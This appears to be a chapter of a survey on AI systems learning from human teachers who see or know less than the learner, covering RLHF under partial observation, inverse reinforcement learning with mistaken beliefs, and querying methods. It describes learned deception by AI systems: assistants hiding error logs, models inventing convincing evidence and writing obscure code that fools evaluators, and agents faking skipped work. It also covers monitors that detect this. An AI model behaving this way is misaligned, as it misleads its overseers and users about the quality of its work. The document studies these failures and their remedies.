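The problem would disappear if the teacher reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the learner behaves. Such a teacher could give feedback that is correct on average without observing anything, by calculating what the learner's policy usually achieves. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

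### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

When behaviour looks better than it is, the difference G_obs − G is its overestimation error. When it looks worse than it is, the difference G − G_obs is its underestimation error. Averaging over everything a policy does gives the policy's own overestimation error, E⁺, and underestimation error, E⁻, so that

$$\text{apparent return} = \text{true return} + E^+ - E^-.$$

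Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return.

The robot hand is a case of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

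Their main theorem applies when the same events always look the same to the teacher. If RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent return, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof follows from the equation above. The selected policy has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification. For example, if the best policy is worth 10 but appears to be worth 9, a policy worth 6 is selected only if it appears to be worth more than 9. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then exceed the best policy's by more than 4, the difference in their true returns.

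The learner does not need to intend any of this. Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so a robot hand with no concept of a viewer can count as deceptive. The result also extends to direct preference optimisation. The theorem shows what form the failure takes when a limited view causes RLHF to fail, but not how often this happens.

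### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the teacher sees only the log file. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips, which is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also try to install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The teacher dislikes a hidden failure more than a visible one, by 1 point in the tests that Lang and colleagues ran.

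If the log ends after the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the teacher gives the second explanation a probability of h, the teacher's expected total for this log is 1 − 6h. The table compares the assistant's options in two of the paper's test cases.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent return (h = 50%) | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent return (h = 90%) |
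|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. Each success earns 11 in total. Each failure with hidden errors is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the teacher, so hiding errors looks 1.5 points better on average than it is.

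A teacher who suspects that a log conceals a failure can still reward the assistant for hiding errors. A failure in the log gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4, while hiding it gives 1 − 6h, where h is the probability the teacher assigns to a concealed failure. Hiding the failure therefore gives the higher total whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%.

When installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But stopping there leaves a short log, and a teacher who is 90% sure that the short log conceals a failure will rate this choice very badly. The assistant therefore learns to attempt the CUDA installation, which usually fails, and to leave the errors visible so that the teacher can see it isn't hiding anything. This behaviour is called overjustification, and here it lowers the assistant's score by 3.5 points.

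If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard RLHF never teaches the assistant to stop, however suspicious or trusting the teacher is. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas trying CUDA with errors hidden leaves either that same log or a visible success.

In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Here the default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Suppose the chance of success is 50%. A teacher who is 90% sure that silence means success teaches the assistant not to bother with NumPy. A teacher who is only 10% sure teaches it to produce a long, detailed log that the teacher would prefer not to see. The assistant's behaviour switches when the teacher's confidence is 30%. (By the formal definitions, the assistant that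 skips NumPy also counts as overjustifying, although it has justified nothing, so the name is not always a good guide to the behaviour.)

To check these predictions, Lang and colleagues trained learners on a simulated teacher's choices. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so with four exceptions. The tests confirm the mechanism, but only in tiny, hand-built environments with a teacher who calculates expected returns perfectly.

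### What a learner can recover if it knows the teacher's beliefs

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it models its teacher incorrectly. Suppose a teacher prefers a short log to a log with an error. A learner that knew what the teacher saw and what they concluded from it could attribute this preference to the teacher's optimism about short logs, instead of inferring that hidden failures are good.

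This helps, but even unlimited comparisons may not fully determine the teacher's goals. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the teacher considers the two cases equally likely. Their feedback then reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. Both are actually worth 10, but the feedback would be the same if a success with errors suppressed were worth 20 and an ordinary success were worth nothing. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of its teacher's beliefs.

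Lang and colleagues describe exactly which possibilities remain. Apart from a constant, two return functions lead to the same feedback if the difference between them, D, averages to zero under the teacher's belief:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o) \times D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation sequence } o.$$

D must also be a return that we could get by adding up some reward's values state by state. They call the set of all such differences the ambiguity.

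The second requirement sometimes removes the ambiguity, as in the NumPy example. From a silent log alone, the learner can work out only the average of two values, the value of stopping and the value of a quiet success. But it can work out the value of stopping from the other logs, and then solve for the value of a quiet success.

Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four test cases, two from each example, while a learner that knew the teacher's beliefs found it in three. That learner failed in the CUDA case with 50% suspicion, where it still learned to hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA case to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity remained there too.

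They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the teacher's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Where ambiguity remains, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF. In both cases, the learner needs to be told or find out what the teacher believes.

### Evaluators with three minutes

Lack of time also limits what a teacher sees. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes language models more convincing to hurried people but no more accurate.

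Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average nearly 4,000 words. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of an average passage in that time. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose.

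Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. The remaining evaluators were 35 freelancers for the passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programs. They were paid more for correct judgements. People without a time limit had established the ground truth by settling the right answers to the questions and writing an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

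During training, Wen and colleagues replaced the evaluators with cheaper substitutes. For the passages, they used two reward models. They trained a general one on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and a task-specific one on people's verdicts on arguments about the passages. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

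The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
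| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

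In each case, at least 71% of the evaluators made more errors after training, including nine of the ten programmers, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. It was not due to lack of effort either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues found that, after training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one pair of programs, the one written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The one written before training passed 58.3%, but was so clearly laid out that its error was easy to find.

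A control experiment suggests that the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF in which misleading behaviour had emerged unintentionally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had wanted to build on the experiment but found problems in its code.

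For the questions about passages, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

The model in training received little more, because the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. This is only a model's estimate, but GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full passage in 95% and 92% of cases, so it was competent at the task.

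A model in this position can usually only guess, and it can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before RLHF, the model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They then repaired the experiment for the general reward model. Both models received the full passage, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. (A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it was large either way.)

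Because they had changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues ran a further version with the new model and instructions but with the passages missing or cut short as before. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. In this version accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This doesn't fit their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The missing text explains why the model could not become much more accurate, but the fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. This version also doesn't show whether people would still be misled, since the original finding was that approval rose while accuracy hardly changed.

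Only a new human study could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. Each training run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days, and their budget was tight. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model lacked the passages too.

They also did not repeat the programming experiment, but they checked its code and found that it had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence, though it comes from ten evaluators, and the increase in their errors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

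### The reply, and what the critics still accept

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They describe the experiment as a model organism, which in this field means a system with a deliberate flaw that researchers build to study the flaw's effects. They had never instructed, trained or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They left out the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories have enough.

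The reply is convincing about Wen and colleagues' intentions, but less convincing about whether the setup was realistic. Even a hurried person can skim a passage or look up a quotation, and the evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them. Wen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which judges could not read the whole text, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The original paper did not discuss the omission. Its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the inputs listed for the model in training, which did see the beginning, so a reader could not have worked out what was missing.

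The experiment also differs from the situation Lang and colleagues analysed, in which the teacher sees less than the reward model. Here the evaluators could consult the passage, but the reward model had no access to it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that when a teacher simply sees less, the reward model should be given only what the teacher saw. By the same logic, a reward model that stands in for people who have the passage should be given it too.

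The passage results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the original one. If a learner usually cannot find the right answer and its reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training makes the learner more persuasive, and people believe its wrong answers. The results are weak evidence about systems in which the learner has enough information to find the right answer and the reward is based on enough information to identify it.

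Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in commercial systems. However, those systems were learning from their users rather than from paid annotators. This matters because a company can give annotators instructions, time and reference material, but has little control over what users check before they rate an answer. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rated answers without seeing the web pages that the system had read.

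Seeing only part of what the learner did is also different from failing to foresee the results. Liang and colleagues make this distinction for their shopping chatbot, whose customers would not have known how their purchases would turn out even if they had seen everything that happened during the conversation.

More recent evidence comes from agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Evaluators often see only an agent's final result, so the agent can pretend to have done work it skipped. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained small agents to play roles, answer questions with a search tool and shop online, and several kinds of deception emerged. They countered these with a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception. A third model checks each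 report, and the agent loses reward if the third model confirms it.

In the role-playing task, this reduced deception 26.0% more effectively than the best alternative. It also worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. These tests concern rewards based on outcomes more than feedback from human teachers, but like the white lines that exposed the robot hand, the remedy gives the evaluator evidence it could not see before. The proof that it eliminates deception assumes that the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving and that the checker never scores a false report above a true one.

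## Can the learner work out what its teacher does not know?

If a learner knows its teacher is unaware of the ice, it can ignore that teacher's advice about the short corridor and still trust the rest. Usually, though, nobody tells the learner what its teacher believes, so it has to infer those beliefs from the same behaviour it uses to infer the teacher's goals. People often manage this with each other. When a colleague pulls at a locked door, we assume they want to go through it and think it is unlocked.

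### A closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together. In the main example, a person crosses a small map to find lunch. They take a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, then eat at a vegetarian café that they could have reached sooner.

The program describes a possible walker by how much they would enjoy each restaurant, how likely they think each one is to be open, how easily they give in to temptation, and how randomly they act. The walker follows the Boltzmann-rational model, except that the value of each move depends on what the walker believes, not on what is true. For every combination of these properties, the program works out how likely such a person would be to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes' rule:

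$$P(\text{walker} \mid \text{route}) \propto P(\text{route} \mid \text{walker}) \times P(\text{walker}).$$

In a simplified version, suppose the walker likes either noodles or the café best and thinks the noodle shop is either open or closed, with all four combinations equally likely initially. Someone who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open takes the route past it 90% of the time. Everyone else takes that route 10% of the time, by mistake. After the program sees the walker take this route, the probability that the walker wanted noodles and had a false belief is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 75%. The total probability that they like noodles best is 83%, even though they ate at the café. If the program had assumed the walker knew the shop was closed, its estimate would have stayed at 50%.

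A rival explanation is that the walker took the long way round to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The program allows for this by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Such a person may plan to eat at the café but stop for doughnuts when they get close to the shop. If they can foresee this, they may choose a longer route.

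Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the walk past the noodle shop in their own words. Another 31 explained a different walk, in which somebody set off towards the café but stopped at the farther of two doughnut shops. For both walks, people's three most common explanations were also the three that the program rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation, which explains these routes only if the walker's liking for the two kinds of food falls within a narrow range.

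In the last experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 59% that the walker really preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the confidence interval for the human figure runs from 47% to 61%, so people may have been evenly split. The researchers also had no real walker whose tastes they could check. The experiments show that the program's conclusions are much the same as those of human onlookers. But onlookers can be wrong too, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

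### Learning a person's mistaken physics

A belief about whether a shop is open is a single fact. Many of the mistakes that matter in robotics are about how things move, and these affect every action a person takes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that people act sensibly according to their own idea of the physics, and tried to recover that idea. In their model, a person in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to e raised to Q(s, a), where

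$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability, in the person's mind, that the action leads to state s′. R is the reward for that step, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real physics for T and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues split the problem in two:

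1. They watch the person do several tasks whose rewards they already know, and solve for T. The result is the physics under which the person's actions would have made the most sense.
2. They keep this T for new tasks, where they don't know what the person wants, and use it to interpret what the person does.

One known task is not enough to work out what a person believes about the physics. If they are always trying to reach the same spot, a belief that every button leads there would explain all of their behaviour. Tasks with other targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour in every task. The method also assumes that these beliefs stay the same throughout, which is reasonable for someone who has had some practice with a machine but still finds it awkward.

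In a simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares without knowing that the controls were scrambled, so that "left" might move them down. A learner that assumed the user understood the controls could not infer the reward, but one that first worked out the user's beliefs about the controls from known tasks inferred it accurately. A third learner, which tried to estimate the beliefs and the reward at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

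Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. Their actions made the most sense in a slower version of the game, as if they underestimated gravity. Hong and colleagues' players made the same mistake. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that used the slower physics to predict where the player expected each key press to take the craft. It then fired whichever engine would actually take the craft closest to that place.

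With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which probably made landing easier. The study had no condition in which the craft was only slowed down, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from getting the players' beliefs right. The method's ability to discover what a person wants was tested only in simulation, not with real players.

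### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The poor result for estimating beliefs and rewards together reflects a general problem, which the parcel robot can illustrate. Suppose a teacher thinks that a robot in the short corridor falls with probability p, and values a fall at f points. In reality p is 50% and f is −30. To this teacher, the corridor seems to be worth

$$(1-p) \times 17 + p \times (f - 3) = 17 - p\,(20 - f).$$

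The robot can learn the product p(20 − f) from the teacher's comparisons, but not p and f separately. If the teacher prefers the short corridor to the long one by a margin of 4, the product is zero. The teacher may never have heard of the ice (p = 0), or may know about it and value a fall at +20, as much as a delivery. The robot should avoid the short corridor in the first case and use it in the second.

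Less extreme preferences are just as ambiguous. If the teacher thinks the short corridor is worth 10, the product is 7. The teacher may think falls are terrible but rare (f = −30, p = 14%), neutral and fairly common (f = 0, p = 35%), or enjoyable and very common (f = 10, p = 70%). More comparisons between these routes would not help, because all three teachers would give the same answers with the same frequencies. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a program like the one for the noodle shop would return whatever its designers had assumed.

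Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility of Deducing Preferences and Rationality from Human Policy*. Whatever a person does, at least three explanations fit perfectly. The person may be fully rational and want to do what they did. They may want the opposite and always choose the option they want least. Or they may want nothing and simply follow fixed habits. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation can show which is correct.

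Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot tell a person's wants from their errors just by preferring the simplest explanation. A true account of the wants and errors has to be detailed enough to reproduce everything the person does. The explanation that they want to do exactly what they do needs little more than a description of that behaviour, so it is hardly more complicated than the true account and may be simpler. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true account, one in front of the wants and one in front of the way the person pursues them.

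In practice, learners get around this by assuming something they cannot observe. Reddy and colleagues assume they know the goals of some tasks. Evans and colleagues allow only a few kinds of false belief and bias. The parcel robot would only need to assume that nobody values a fall above zero, which rules out f = 20 and leaves only p = 0. These are sensible assumptions about people, but if one is wrong, the learner may never find out from the teacher's behaviour.

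Another idea is to learn people's biases from data instead of writing them down in advance. Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but a planner that a network can learn is less exact than an ordinary planning algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This approach also doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because the network still needs known rewards or some assumption about how rational people are.

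A learner that identifies the teacher's false belief may still not find out what the teacher wants. Suppose the robot's previous job had a known penalty of 30 points for a fall, and the teacher recommended the short corridor for that job too. The robot can conclude that the teacher is unaware of the ice. But a teacher who never expects a fall has p = 0, so the product p(20 − f) is zero for every value of f. The robot therefore cannot tell from the teacher's recommendation how much the teacher would mind a fall.

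### Teachers who are still learning

So far, the teacher's beliefs have stayed fixed, but real people often find out what works, or even what they like, while the learner is collecting data from them. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of this situation. In it, a robot helps a person who is still learning which option is best in a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs are unknown at first, like a row of slot machines. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier study assumes the person is either close to optimal or always takes the option that looks best so far, and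 that its robot aims to help, not to work out the rewards. They asked what a machine can infer about the rewards when it sees a person's actions but not the payoffs, and found that the answer depends on how the person learns.

In the first model, we know only that the person improves, meaning that their average regret per choice (the reward they miss by not taking the best action) shrinks towards zero. A machine can then find the best action simply by assuming that the person's latest action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total regret is at most 1 point more than the person's.

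However, the machine cannot learn what the other actions are worth. Someone who sends every parcel by the lift is behaving ideally if the lift is the only good route, but also if all the routes are equally good. The machine cannot tell which is true, however long it watches. This matters if the lift breaks down and the machine has to choose between a corridor worth 13 and one worth −8.

In the second model, the person keeps making some mistakes, which the machine can learn from. The person chooses actions according to the Boltzmann-rational model, using their own estimates of the rewards, and these estimates gradually approach the truth. The machine counts how often the person takes each action and uses those frequencies to infer the difference in value between actions. With β = 0.5, a fully informed person would take the lift in about 82% of deliveries and the long corridor in about 18%.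 The difference in value is then ln(82/18) / 0.5, or about 3 points, which is correct. The person's early mistakes affect the estimate less and less as the record grows.

The table summarises what Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved and what they only conjecture.

| What the machine tries to recover | Person whose average regret shrinks to zero | Person who becomes Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
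| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Possible |

The machine can recover every value in the last column, although the easier goals remain conjectures. For a single repeated choice, good estimates of all the values would also give the best action, so the open question is how quickly the machine can find it. This could be slow, because the proven guarantee begins only when the person has taken every action at least once, and it is weak for actions they rarely take. With β = 0.5, an informed person would use the icy corridor about once in 200,000 deliveries. The machine also has to know β. If it assumed β = 1, it would estimate the difference between the lift and the long corridor as 1.5 points instead of 3.

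Both models also assume that the person's beliefs eventually become correct. That is plausible for someone who makes the deliveries and feels every fall, but less so for a teacher who recommends a route and never hears what happened, since nothing would correct their belief about the ice.

### What an evaluator believes an AI has done

The same approach could help people supervise capable AI systems. If an evaluator praises a robot hand that only appears to hold a ball, a learner that knows about the mistake can treat the praise as praise for really holding the ball. Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation describes the evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is more than anyone could write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* replaces these probabilities with a list of features, such as whether a program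 is valid or contains a security flaw. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, calculated using the features they believe are present.

In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator judges computer programs. The table shows how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The ratings use illustrative evaluator weights of −10 for a security flaw, −4 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 5 for validity.

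| Program | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Program D contains a security flaw that the evaluator has missed. A learner that sees only the ratings of A to D can work out from D that validity is worth 5, from B that simplicity is worth 1, and from A that a syntax error is worth −4. But it cannot work out what a security flaw is worth, because the evaluator never thought they were looking at one. A reward that favours programs with security flaws would fit these ratings perfectly.

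Adding program E solves the problem. The evaluator notices the flaw in E and rates it −5, so the learner can work out that a flaw is worth −10. It can then correct the value of D from 5 to −5. The general condition is that every feature combination that can actually occur must be a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has at some point believed they were seeing. The evaluator can misjudge many pieces of work, as long as they recognise each important feature often enough for the learner to separate its effect from those of the others.

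The parcel robot could use the same method. A teacher who never expects a fall won't reveal how bad a fall is by comparing routes, but will by rating a clip in which a robot visibly falls. The robot can combine that rating with its own knowledge of how often falls happen.

However, the learner must already know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each one is present in any piece of work, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. In the programming example, the learner has to detect security flaws better than the evaluator does and know which ones the evaluator will miss. The evaluator teaches it only how much the flaws matter.

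An approximate model of the evaluator can be enough. The paper defines one model as covering another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. If the learner's model covers the evaluator's actual thinking and leaves no ambiguity of its own, any reward that fits the ratings will give the right values. The learner's features can differ from the evaluator's, provided that weighted sums of them can reproduce the evaluator's features, both for what is there and for what the evaluator believes is there.

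Making a model more flexible helps it cover more possible evaluators, but it can also bring the ambiguity back. For instance, some evaluators don't care whether a scene is the original or its mirror image. A model that gives mirror images the same reward covers these evaluators and, in the paper's example, leaves no ambiguity. A model that allows any reward also covers them, but it cannot rule out a reward of +1 for a scene and −1 for its mirror image. If the evaluator cannot tell which one they are seeing, these rewards cancel out and do not affect the ratings.

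The paper suggests building such a model in practice by taking its features from inside a large AI model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in a model's internal activity. The AI model has to be very capable, because some features people care about are hard to detect, such as whether an attempted proof of a conjecture is correct.

Imitating the evaluator's mistakes may be harder. The paper suggests telling the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. The paper calls this the most speculative part of its proposal and does not test it. A model that imitates a mistaken person may still represent the truth internally, and then its features would not match the person's beliefs. An earlier version will have blind spots, but they may differ from a person's.

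### Asking about the gaps

A robot can infer what a teacher has left out, but it can also ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

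The researchers describe this with a separate β for each feature of the task. The demonstrations depend on β multiplied by the weight that the person gives to the feature, so a product once again hides its two factors. An important feature that the person neglected looks the same as an unimportant one. Their method, ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying), tries to tell them apart:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it.
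2. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.
3. The robot names the remaining features that vary too much, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.
4. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it asked about, and on the old ones for the rest.

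In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method usually recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. After the robot named the neglected feature, new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when people gave extra demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when they gave them after watching the robot's current behaviour. People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

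Most of this improvement came from the last step of the method. When the researchers gave all demonstrations equal weight, the score fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The question seems to have helped mainly by giving the robot information about what the person was paying attention to. It did not make the work feel easier. Five participants preferred watching the robot, and five preferred being told what it was unsure about.

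*Asking Smarter Questions* has the robot ask the person to compare movements instead, because someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected features, because those are the ones the robot is uncertain about.

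Across 20 simulated cases, the learned reward scored 13.0% higher than one learned through standard questioning after five comparisons, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage in a single case was 30.8%. Telling the simulated person to focus on the neglected feature helped at first, but when there was only one such feature, the results later declined. Someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop gives no information about how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright.

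In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer. Participants rated the physical effort at 3.8, while the people who had guided the robot arm in the earlier study rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

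In both studies, the researchers told participants the task's goals beforehand and made sure that the robot named the right feature. The experiments therefore tested people who knew the answer but had not conveyed it well. Asking about the lift could also help a teacher who has never thought of it.

The teacher who does not know about the ice is harder to help. They recommend the short corridor every time, so their advice lacks the variation that would prompt ASQ to ask a question. If the robot asked anyway, the teacher would confidently give the same answer. They would change their mind if the robot told them that half of all robots fall there, but the robot would first have to learn this from another source.

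## Can the learner become better than its teacher?

A robot whose teacher recommends the icy corridor can learn something the teacher does not know, because it can discover the ice by falling on it. Suppose it follows the advice for ten deliveries and keeps count of its own points. The short, icy corridor will still look better than the long one only if the robot crosses the ice ten times without a fall, which has a probability of about one in 1,000. The robot loses points by learning this way, since ten trips by lift would have earned about 240 more.

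A learner can surpass its teacher if it has information that does not come from the teacher's judgement, or if it does not copy the teacher's errors. A teacher's performance is easier to surpass than their judgement. The agents that outscored their trainers at Bowling still relied on them to tell good play from bad. The parcel robot ends up with better judgement than its teacher because the falls give it evidence that does not depend on the teacher.

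### A reward that corrects the advice

If a reward arrives only at the end of a task, a learner that acts at random may take a long time to earn it. Advice gets the learner there sooner, and the reward then shows whether the advice was good. Even an approximate reward, called a proxy reward, can do this. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined one with corrections from a teacher who also makes mistakes. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three steps:

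1. The learner acts, and the teacher looks at short segments of what it did. In each segment, the teacher can pick a moment and name a better action.
2. The learner adjusts its estimates until the teacher's action has a higher value than the alternatives in that situation, by a fixed margin.
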